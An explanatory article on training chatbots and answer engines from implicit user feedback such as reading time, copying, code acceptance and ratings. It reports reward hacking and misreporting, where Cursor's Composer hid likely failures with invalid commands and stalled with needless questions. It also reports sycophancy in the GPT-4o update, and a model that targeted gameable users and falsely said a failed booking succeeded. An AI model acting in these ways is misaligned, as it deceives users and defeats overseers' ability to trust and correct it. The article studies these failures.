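Dividing by length doesn't solve this. Another reader finds the address in each answer and stops after ten seconds. That is 0.125 seconds per word for the short answer and 0.025 for the long one, so the long answer scores one-fifth as high, even though the reader got the same thing from both. Comparing answers of similar length to similar questions is safer, much as Kim and colleagues fitted separate dwell-time curves for different topics and levels of reading difficulty. This takes more data because the engineer has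 to divide the log into many small groups.

Even within a group, the time includes more than reading. If an engine displays its answer as it writes it, users spend some of the time waiting, especially for long answers. A user may also leave the tab open during lunch, or reread a paragraph because it is useful, is badly written or contradicts what they already believed.

Hovering and expanding give some indication of which part of the answer interested the user, so they are more specific than a single reading time for the whole answer. If an answer about the conference has separate sections on the venue and hotels, and the user opens only the hotel section, the engineer can tell that they wanted more detail about hotels. But opening a section shows only that the user expected something useful in it, and they may have opened it because the engine had hidden the one detail they needed.

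### How Google uses engagement

Google uses behavior of this kind to decide when an AI Overview should appear. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, explained the process in January 2026 on CNN's podcast Terms of Service, in the episode *The Best Way to Search for Info Online in the AI Era*. The system tries an overview for a certain kind of question and measures how people respond. If "no one really clicked on it or engaged with it or valued it" (GoTranscript, *Google's Evolving Search with AI and Chatbots (Full Transcript)*), the overview stops appearing, and the system applies the result more widely. Stein's example was a search for a new quarterback, where people may prefer photos, profiles and links to social media.

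This is an easier use of engagement than training a model to write better answers. Google only has to decide whether to show an overview for a type of question, so it can pool many searches. Pooling averages out much of the random variation in people's behavior, but not biases that affect all of those searches. If an overview gives the length of the Golden Gate Bridge in its first line, a satisfied reader may have no reason to click or expand anything. A system that counted only visible engagement would learn to remove some of its best overviews. Stein said that Google looks at "lots of metrics" but didn't list them, so it isn't clear how the company handles this case.

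The European Commission faced the same problem when it ordered Google in July 2026 to share search data with competitors, including chatbots that search the web. According to PPC Land, the Commission said that a long stay on the results page can be the best available sign that a direct answer satisfied someone, since there may be nothing to click. Companies that might use the data rated dwell time's importance at 4.2 out of 5. Google must share dwell time, along with data on hovering, scrolling and expanding, but doesn't have to explain how it interprets the data.

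Even the best available sign can be weak. Williams and colleagues found no correlation between total time on the page and satisfaction, and in Lagun and colleagues' experiment the box stayed on screen longer when it was irrelevant. Google's competitors will also get less detail than Google has. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google must replace exact durations with time intervals to protect privacy. Wide intervals would hide differences as small as those Lagun and colleagues measured, which were less than two seconds.

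### Predicting preferences from the mouse and eyes

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading behavior could train a language model. The researchers built a dataset, IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), by hiring people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They kept 59 of the 83 participants after checking how much of each answer the participants had looked at and how well they summarized their conversations. In 641 of the dataset's 1,336 tasks, the worker saw one answer. In the other 695, the worker saw two answers from different models side by side.

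Workers picked a topic they wanted to learn about from a list of Wikipedia titles. They had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation. The answers came from four models, including DeepSeek V3 and a version of Claude Sonnet. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. After each answer, workers gave a rating and said which of the two answers on the screen they preferred. If there was only one, they compared it with the previous answer.

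On average, workers paid more attention to the beginning of an answer than to the rest, but their reading patterns varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer. The mouse pointer was a poor guide to where they were looking in short answers, but it followed their gaze closely in longer ones, because they had to put it inside the text box to scroll.

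The researchers then used this behavior to predict which of two answers a worker preferred. Their model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included how long the worker spent on each answer, how far they read, and simple facts about the text, such as its length. They compared the random forest with a reward model whose only inputs were the question and the two answers.

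To see whether better predictions led to better training, the researchers trained eight small language models, with one to four billion parameters, to imitate the collected answers. They then used DPO to favor the answers that each predictor had chosen. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The gain in the table is the average improvement over the same models before DPO.

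| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting the worker's choice | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | (no prediction needed) | 0.11 |

The text-only model was hardly better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. A larger model didn't help, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 53% without any training on the data. The researchers think this is because the answers from all four models were good, with few errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. Under those conditions, reading behavior contained information about the worker's preference that the text didn't.

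The study's two main results come from different predictors. The one that used both mouse and gaze was the most accurate, raising accuracy from 55% to 64%, but training on its choices gave a gain of only 0.19. With standard errors of about 0.05, that isn't clearly different from the text-only gain of 0.12. Training on the choices of the predictor that used the mouse without the webcam gave a gain of 0.35. The researchers suspect that the combined predictor had learned some of the noise in the gaze data. A mouse-only predictor would be convenient for a company, which can record pointer movements much more easily than eye movements.

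The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful inputs by training on the whole dataset, including the examples they later used for testing. When they used every input instead, accuracy with mouse and gaze was 60.7%. Some of the difference may be a real benefit of removing useless inputs, but the study can't show how much.

These results also don't show that mouse movements are better training data than people's stated choices. The predictors gave a confidence score with each choice, and the researchers used a form of DPO that gives more weight to the confident ones. The workers only said which answer they preferred, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for their choices. The researchers attribute the poor result from the workers' choices to the missing confidence scores.

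In a small check with human raters, pairs of workers judged Llama 3.2 3B's answers to 30 questions. They gave the version trained on mouse and gaze data an overall score 0.38 points higher than the version before DPO, and found its answers more relevant but slightly less informative. The two workers in each pair often disagreed, with a correlation of 0.25 between their overall scores. The check did not include the version trained on mouse data alone, which had the largest gain.

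### From paid readers to ordinary users

The workers in the IFLLM study behaved differently from most people who use an answer engine. They were paid, they couldn't finish in under 90 seconds, and they had to rate each answer before asking another question. Someone who reads one line to find a fact and then leaves could not have completed a task, so the data doesn't include the most common use of an answer engine. The data also depends heavily on a few people, since 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks.

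The side-by-side layout made prediction easier too. With two answers on the screen, researchers can compare the time a worker spends on each, which cancels out some of the differences between fast and slow readers. An answer engine normally shows one answer. When Chang and colleagues used the same kinds of behavior to predict workers' ratings of single answers, they could explain only about 5% of the variation. They did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, at 62.9%, but that test had just 248 examples.

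The website was designed for a computer with a mouse and a webcam. A phone has no pointer, so the engine would have to rely on the viewport and swipes. Even on a computer, much of the mouse signal came from users having to scroll inside a text box. The signal could weaken if they scrolled with the keyboard or if the whole answer fitted on the screen.

Privacy is another obstacle. The workers agreed to the recording, and the researchers didn't save any video. The researchers warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. A website needs permission to use a camera, but it can record the pointer without the user noticing.

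Chang and colleagues' predictor also can't score an answer until someone has read it, unlike a text-based reward model such as WildReward. Each further round of training would therefore require showing the new model's answers to users and recording how they read them.

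## Copying, sharing and accepting an answer

Reading time is hard to interpret because people have to read an answer before they can judge it. Using an answer, for example by copying it, is stronger evidence that it is good, because people usually do so after judging it. Someone who pastes a hotel's address into an email has decided that the address is worth passing on, and may look foolish if it's wrong.

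### What the product can log

A browser produces an event when someone copies text, just as it does when they click, so a website can log both.

| Action | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the copy button | The user wants the whole answer | They want to check it with another tool, or to quote it in a complaint |
| Selecting and copying a passage | That passage is useful | They are about to search for it because they doubt it |
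| Sharing a link | The answer is worth showing to someone | The answer is absurd |
| Exporting to a document | The user wants to keep the answer | They plan to rewrite most of it |
| Regenerating the answer | The first answer was disappointing | They want a second version to compare |
| Editing after pasting | The edited part was wrong | They are adapting a good answer to their own situation |

When a user regenerates an answer, engineers have two answers to the same question to compare. If the user ignores the first and copies the second, they probably preferred the second, much as a searcher who skips link 2 and clicks link 3 probably preferred link 3. An edit can also supply the right text, as when a user changes "a 10-minute walk" to "a 40-minute walk". But changing "Hi" to "Dear" may only reflect who the email is for. The engine can log these edits only if the user makes them in the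 product's own editor.

A selected passage also makes credit assignment easier. In the conference trip example, one complaint could apply to any of sixteen decisions. If the user copies only the paragraph about the hotel, the credit goes to at most six of them: the hotel search, its four passages and the writing.

Stack Overflow (2021), a question-and-answer site for programmers, logged every copy on its pages for two weeks and counted 40.6 million. One in four users who visited a question copied something within five minutes. Users copied from code blocks more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text, presumably because programmers need the code in a file but can learn from an explanation by reading it.

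Copying on the site was not always a sign of a good answer. People also copied from questions, perhaps to reproduce the problem, and 288 copies came from one answer with a score of −2. That answer was a shorter version of a better-rated one, so the copies may reflect its quality better than the votes do. The raw data also needed cleaning because holding down Ctrl+C produced hundreds of copy events until the developers fixed the bug.

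### Copying without checking

Once the text leaves the product, the engine usually can't detect whether the user published, corrected or deleted it. It also can't detect how carefully they read it. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 62 people who each wrote an announcement or a public post, with a chatbot and an editor side by side on the screen. The researchers then split each finished draft into single facts and asked its writer a four-option question about each.

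The writers answered 74% of the 1,187 questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They did about equally well on facts they had kept in the chatbot's exact words (73.7%) and facts they had reworded (74.5%). Their scores varied more with how often they edited a fact afterward. They recognized 67.7% of the facts they never edited, 76.3% of those they edited once and 79.4% of those they edited repeatedly. The editing may not have caused the difference, since people may edit the parts they already care about.

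Copying an answer is weak evidence that the user checked every claim in it. If a travel plan lists last year's venue and the user copies the whole plan, a reward based on copying will credit the mistake along with everything else.

Copying can also be a poor guide to how much an answer helped. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers solve short coding tasks with various assistants or none. Those who used a chatbot copied code from 35.8% of its replies. Among them, people using CodeLlama-34b finished tasks about 23% faster than those using the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but copied from a slightly smaller share of replies (27% versus 29%). The difference in copying could be chance, but copying clearly didn't reflect the gain in speed. The larger model took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller one, which may have put people off. These models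 are old, but users of newer ones could be just as impatient.

### Copying as preference times action

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on copy actions, and identifies two statistical problems the method has to solve.

First, the log contains no definite negatives. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of this kind of problem, says that an unlabeled example may be truly negative, or it may be a positive one that nobody labeled. An uncopied answer may likewise be bad, or good but not copied.

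The second problem is that the propensity to copy varies by task. People often copy a fact they looked up, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Wang and colleagues' model covers both problems:

copied = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not. Action is 1 if the user would copy a good answer and 0 if they wouldn't copy anything. The user copies an answer only when both are 1. When an answer isn't copied, we can't tell whether the user liked it but wouldn't copy anything, didn't like it but would have copied a good one, or didn't like it and wouldn't have copied anything.

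Suppose 80% of answers are good in both fact lookup and open conversation. Users copy 50% of the good answers in lookup and 5% of those in conversation. For 1,000 answers of each kind, and with the same chance of action for good and bad answers, the groups are:

| Group | Fact lookup | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer, user acts (copied) | 400 | 40 |
| Good answer, user doesn't act | 400 | 760 |
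| Bad answer, user would have copied a good one | 100 | 10 |
| Bad answer, user wouldn't have copied anything | 100 | 190 |

The copy rate is 40% for lookup answers and 4% for conversational ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad would score the lookup answers ten times as high, even though both kinds are equally good. A language model trained on that reward might start giving lists of facts to people who wanted to talk.

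If the engineer knew the propensities, propensity weighting would fix this, as it does for clicks. Each copy would count 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times in lookup and 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times in conversation, giving 800 good answers in both. But the log doesn't contain the propensities, so ImplicitRM is designed to learn them together with the preferences.

It trains two small neural networks on top of a frozen language model. For each question and answer, one estimates *p*, the probability that the answer is good, and the other estimates *a*, the probability that the user acts. Every copied answer goes into the first group. ImplicitRM divides each uncopied answer among the other three groups in these proportions, leaving out a small constant that keeps the arithmetic stable:

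good, no action: p(1 − a) ÷ (1 − pa)

bad, action: (1 − p)a ÷ (1 − pa)

bad, no action: (1 − p)(1 − a) ÷ (1 − pa)

With the true values for conversation, *p* = 0.80 and *a* = 0.05, an uncopied answer is 79% "good, no action", 1% "bad, action" and 20% "bad, no action". The preference network then trains on that answer as 79% good and 21% bad, while the action network trains on it as 1% action and 99% no action. ImplicitRM uses the updated networks' values of *p* and *a* to calculate new proportions, and the cycle repeats.

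### Two explanations for one copy rate

The example used the true values of *p* and *a*, but ImplicitRM has to estimate them. A 4% copy rate could equally mean that 80% of answers are good and users copy 5% of those, or that 5% are good and users copy 80% of those, because 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.

| | Mostly good answers, rarely copied | Mostly bad answers, good ones usually copied |
|---|---|---|
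| Good answers per 1,000 | 800 | 50 |
| Copied | 40 | 40 |
| Uncopied | 960 | 960 |
| Good answers among the uncopied | 760 (79%) | 10 (1%) |

The log contains only the second and third rows, so an engineer can't tell from these totals whether people enjoy the engine or it almost always fails them.

Repeating the training cycle doesn't help. In the simplest version, *p* and *a* each have one value for all conversations. If training starts from p = 0.80, it counts 40 copied and 760 uncopied answers as good, and *p* stays at 0.80. If it starts from p = 0.05 and a = 0.80, it counts 40 + 10 = 50 answers as good, and *p* stays at 0.05. If both start at 0.50, both end at 0.20, because the formulas treat *p* and *a* alike.

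Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) described the general problem in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. If any example can have any propensity, a missing label could always be due to either a low propensity or a low chance of being positive. They therefore require the propensity to depend on fewer attributes than quality does. For instance, an engineer might assume that the chance of copying a good answer depends only on the task, while quality depends on everything in the text.

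Even that isn't enough without a further assumption, for example that every answer in some recognizable group is good. If people copy 5% of the answers in such a group of conversations, then the propensity to copy a good answer in a conversation is 5%, and an overall copy rate of 4% means that 4 ÷ 5 = 80% of the answers are good.

ImplicitRM doesn't impose this restriction, since both networks receive the same representation of the question and answer. They may still reach a sensible result in practice, but that would depend on their design and starting values as well as on the log. Clicks can have a similar problem. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) found that relevance can't always be recovered from click data, even in large real datasets. With clicks, an engineer can experiment by swapping results, but nobody can move a casual conversation into fact lookup to see whether people copy it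 more. Asking a small random sample of users would be simpler. A few dozen honest replies could distinguish a rate of 80% good answers from a rate of 5%, if the people who reply resemble those who don't.

### What the theorem and experiments establish

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training loss is unbiased, meaning that it equals, on average, the loss computed from users' true preferences. They assume that the estimated group proportions equal the true ones. In the conversation example, an engineer would already have to know whether 79% or 1% of the uncopied answers are good, so the theorem doesn't solve the identification problem.

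The derivation also assumes that, for a given question and answer, whether the user acts is independent of whether they like the answer. Someone who saves only the answers they love would violate this assumption. And the method treats every copy as approval, which the researchers list as a limitation because some copies are mistakes.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a good reward model, either. If the preference network rates nearly every answer as good, the formulas assign nearly every uncopied answer to "good, no action", which makes the network's ratings appear correct. Bekker and colleagues had noted the same flaw in a similar objective, where predicting that everything is positive always gives an expected loss of zero.

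Wang and colleagues simulated copying on three public datasets of answers with quality or safety labels. They split the labels into good and bad at the median, generated artificial copies and hid the labels during training. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained on the test data.

| Dataset | Uncopied treated as bad | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
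|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, although some other methods had a lower average absolute error on the first two. It helped most when users rarely copied answers. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the naive method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of good answers but only 0.10 when they copied 90%.

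The researchers also used the reward models to train language models to be safer. With ImplicitRM, 92.6% of one model's replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench were safe, according to an AI judge, compared with 83.8% for the naive method and 90.6% for the best competing method.

However, the simulation left out the difference between tasks that motivated the method. The chance that an answer was copied depended on whether it was good, not on what the user had asked for, and the researchers then adjusted the number of copies at random. Every good answer in a dataset therefore had the same chance of being copied, which is the assumption behind simpler methods. The results are evidence that ImplicitRM can find good answers among uncopied ones, but the simulation didn't test whether it would remove the tenfold advantage of fact lookup.

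The researchers found that freezing the action network lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646, and concluded that propensities vary. But freezing the network at the wrong values could also lower R², even if the true propensity were constant. Another weakness of the safety results is that the simulated users copied safe answers, whereas a real user who asks how to evade antivirus software would be more likely to copy the harmful one.

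### Accepting and rejecting code

Code assistants have much more of this data, including rejections, which are close to true negatives. An autocomplete tool shows suggested code at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions.

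What counts as a rejection still depends partly on how the software defines it. In an open-source version of this kind of training, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the software logs a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It can therefore log a rejection when the programmer was only interrupted. But a programmer who types something else over the suggestion has given a fairly clear response, and readers of an answer don't need to give one.

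Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses these events to train its autocomplete model, Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, then:

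expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model earns the most reward by showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance and withholding the rest. Each training step needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Those figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main improvement was fewer interruptions.

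Acceptance has its own biases. Mozannar and colleagues note that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it displayed as formatted code, then delete it. They propose checking whether accepted code is still there later, and did so after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Programmers accepted only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, but the ones they accepted from the larger model survived more often. Survival reflected the models' effect on productivity more closely than acceptance did.

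According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing on Copilot's acceptance rate can favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. During training, an early version of the model then wrote long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

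Cursor later applied similar training to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could use users' responses to produce an improved version in about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The company gave no margins of error.

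Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this kept the failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

The other case was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't penalize code that Composer didn't write. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Such questions are sometimes useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the editing rate fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

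Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than simulated tests to expose such tricks, because people with work to finish will notice them. They say that raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want. But in both cases the model raised its reward without doing what users wanted, and engineers had to correct it.

### What doesn't carry over to answers

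An answer engine could have the same problem with clarifying questions. If it lost reward for an uncopied answer but not for a question, it could avoid the loss by repeatedly asking a traveler about their budget, preferred neighborhood and other details instead of recommending a hotel. Tab can stay silent and earn zero reward because the programmer carries on typing, but a traveler who gets only questions still needs a hotel.

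Answer engines also mostly can't see whether users keep what they copy, which is the evidence that was used to correct acceptance rates for code. Code usually stays in the editor, where Cursor can check later whether the programmer kept it, but the hotel's address goes into an email or a calendar that the engine can't see. An answer engine with a built-in document editor could do the same check, but only for people who write there, and they probably ask for drafts more often than for facts.

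Survival is also more meaningful for code. A programmer can run the code and often finds out within minutes whether it works. A wrong walking time can stay in a travel plan until the traveler makes the walk, so an answer may survive because nobody has tested it.

Code assistants also get a response to a small, specific change. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. If an answer engine spent an hour preparing a report, a user copying the finished text would be making such a judgment, but the credit would have to be divided among far more than sixteen decisions.

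## Ratings, and models that learn to please

When a user copies an answer, an engineer has to guess why. A rating, such as a thumbs-up, a number of stars or an emoji, seems to show the user's opinion directly, but few people give one. A model trained on ratings also learns to win approval, sometimes by giving less accurate answers.

### Who rates answers

Researchers often say that 1% to 3% of users rate answers. Chang and colleagues repeat the figure in their paper on mouse and eye data, citing *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *DRIFT* reports no data of its own on this and cites only a May 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a company that sells analytics for AI products. The range may be right, but it is safer to treat it as a rule of thumb.

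That figure also counts people, while training data consists of rated answers. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages get one. The two figures are compatible. If 2% of users rate answers and each rates one answer in twenty, 0.1% of answers get a rating (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001).

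There is less evidence about who these people are. Wang and colleagues say that such people often hold extreme opinions. At Meta, hearts were most common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. People who check a conference date and leave are probably underrepresented.

Ratings can also give a much more favorable impression than follow-up messages, in which complaints outnumber praise. About 12% of the WildChat conversations that Wang and colleagues used showed dissatisfaction, and 5% showed satisfaction. Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, asked users to rate 5% of its replies from one to four stars. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84.3% of those ratings were four stars and 1.6% were one star.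 Chai's users came to be entertained, which may explain part of the difference.

Asking for ratings more often would produce more data, but Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests make users less satisfied.

### What a thumbs-down is about

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They then had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, evaluate a selection of the feedback forms, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

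The users easily recognized the thumbs but disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, some thought the buttons rated that item and others the whole feature. Opinions varied more when an answer combined text with recommended listings. On an answer engine, this disagreement would make it even harder to tell what caused a dislike.

Some users who had to report a serious problem, such as harmful content, ignored the thumbs at first and looked for a report option or customer support. A missing thumbs-down is therefore weak evidence that an answer was harmless. The ratio of likes to dislikes also depends on the product's design. Products almost always asked for negative feedback but less often for positive, and some accepted only negative feedback on phones.

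Frik and colleagues recommend placing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, with a bold label such as "Share feedback". After voting, users should be able, but not required, to pick from a short list of reasons and add a comment. A separate "Report a problem" option would be for complaints that seem too serious for a thumbs-down. The researchers advise against labeling the buttons "Like" or "Helpful", which could draw attention away from problems such as bias. They preferred thumbs to five stars, which one user said had "too many shades of gray".

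They suggest testing separate rating buttons for each part of a multi-part answer. A thumbs-down on the hotel section of a travel plan would then be as specific a signal as copying that section.

The researchers tested whether the 13 users, aged 36 to 70, understood the prototype. They didn't test whether it collected more or better ratings. A clearer form also can't help a user who doesn't know the answer is wrong.

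### How a small preference for flattery grows

Suppose a traveler asks, "My hotel is a short walk from the venue, isn't it?" The walk takes 40 minutes. One answer agrees and compliments the choice, and another gives the walking time. Suppose also that 52% of the people who rate the flattering answer like it, compared with 48% for the correct one.

At first, the model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time. In a simple form of training, each answer's probability grows in proportion to the share of raters who like it, so after each round:

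new odds of flattery = old odds × (0.52 ÷ 0.48)

| Rounds of training | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 25 | 45% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 99.7% |

Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which would stop this drift at some point. But the model would still drift in the same direction, and a preference of four percentage points can produce a much larger change in its behavior.

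The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or useful. Raters sincerely prefer good news, engineers reward what raters like, and training makes the rewarded wording more common. This can happen even if nobody wants a dishonest model and no outsiders coordinate false ratings.

This is possible because the reward measures the user's approval at the time of reading. The traveler discovers the mistake on the first morning of the conference, after the like has entered the training data. Someone who asked out of curiosity might never discover it.

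In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could give users false beliefs or lead them to judgments and actions at odds with their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand risked severely distorting the user's beliefs. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

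In about 50 cases, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. In another group of about the same size, users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed them when the conversation ended. A later rating might capture the regret in the first group, but users in the second group would probably still approve of Claude's answers.

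These conversations were mostly about personal matters, so the data doesn't prove that the harmful content caused the approval. People who ask for relationship advice may rate all answers more generously than people who ask about software.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

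OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changes to memory, and newer training data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed. The case shows more clearly how OpenAI's checks failed. The update did well in the company's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

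That trial with users measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Since thumbs ratings were also part of the reward, a model that had learned to earn them would probably do well. The trial could confirm that people approved of the new model, but not whether their approval was justified.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would receive a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%. They then compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety (weights of 0.7 and 0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

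| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. Most of the increase came from role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, and the clearest change in the model was a more cheerful tone.

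The model learned to earn reward by saying goodbye. People often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made goodbyes more common. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight on this reward said goodbye each time the user typed gibberish.

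Before the live test, the researchers checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. This strong correlation shows only that the model predicts hearts. The researchers also found that it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized proper refusals. An answer engine that relied on it could become friendlier without becoming more accurate.

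### Finding the users who can be influenced

Meta's changes affected everyone, so people could notice them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to treat a small group differently. They trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users with KTO, which learns from single good-or-bad labels.

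In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that they rated the chatbot positively when it encouraged them. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

A model can earn more likes by adapting to each user than by giving everyone the same kind of answer. As a simplified example, suppose 98 of 100 users like only sensible advice and two like only encouragement. Sensible advice for everyone earns 98 likes, encouragement for everyone earns two, and adapting to each user earns all 100. In the experiment, the simulated users' backgrounds contained cues about which group they were in, and the model learned to use those cues. This happened even when the researchers didn't describe the gameable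 users as gullible.

In another setting, closer to an answer engine, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. People who use an answer engine usually can't see its searches either, so it could learn to hide a failed search.

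The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real people. The researchers used language models as the users and instructed them to reward bad behavior. The researchers also acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Still, the 2% result means that sensible ratings from most users might not protect the rest.

### Training for longer conversations

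Some companies have rewarded engagement instead of ratings. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues trained reward models for Chai on what users did after each reply. The chatbot wrote four replies each time, and the reward model picked one to send. In a 30-day test, the researchers compared three versions with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
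|---|---|---|
| The user continues chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether people would continue chatting produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Even on an entertainment app, where long chats are presumably welcome, length was a poor guide to whether people would return. Length is a worse guide on an answer engine, because a user who needs five messages to get a train time has had a bad experience.

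Conversation length also depends on how quickly the model replies. Adding a one-second delay to Chai's replies shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found a similar effect in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site for comparing chatbots. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, but that share fell by about two percentage points when the first answers took about 2.7 times as long as expected for their length. Rewarding an engine for follow-up questions might therefore favor quick answers over carefully researched ones.

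A model can also write answers that prolong a chat. Suppose 20% of users reply to a complete answer about hotels, and 45% reply when the answer leaves out the prices and ends with "Would you like to know what they cost?" A reward for continued conversation would favor the second answer, although it is less useful. Offers like this aren't always bad, since some users want a next step they hadn't thought of.

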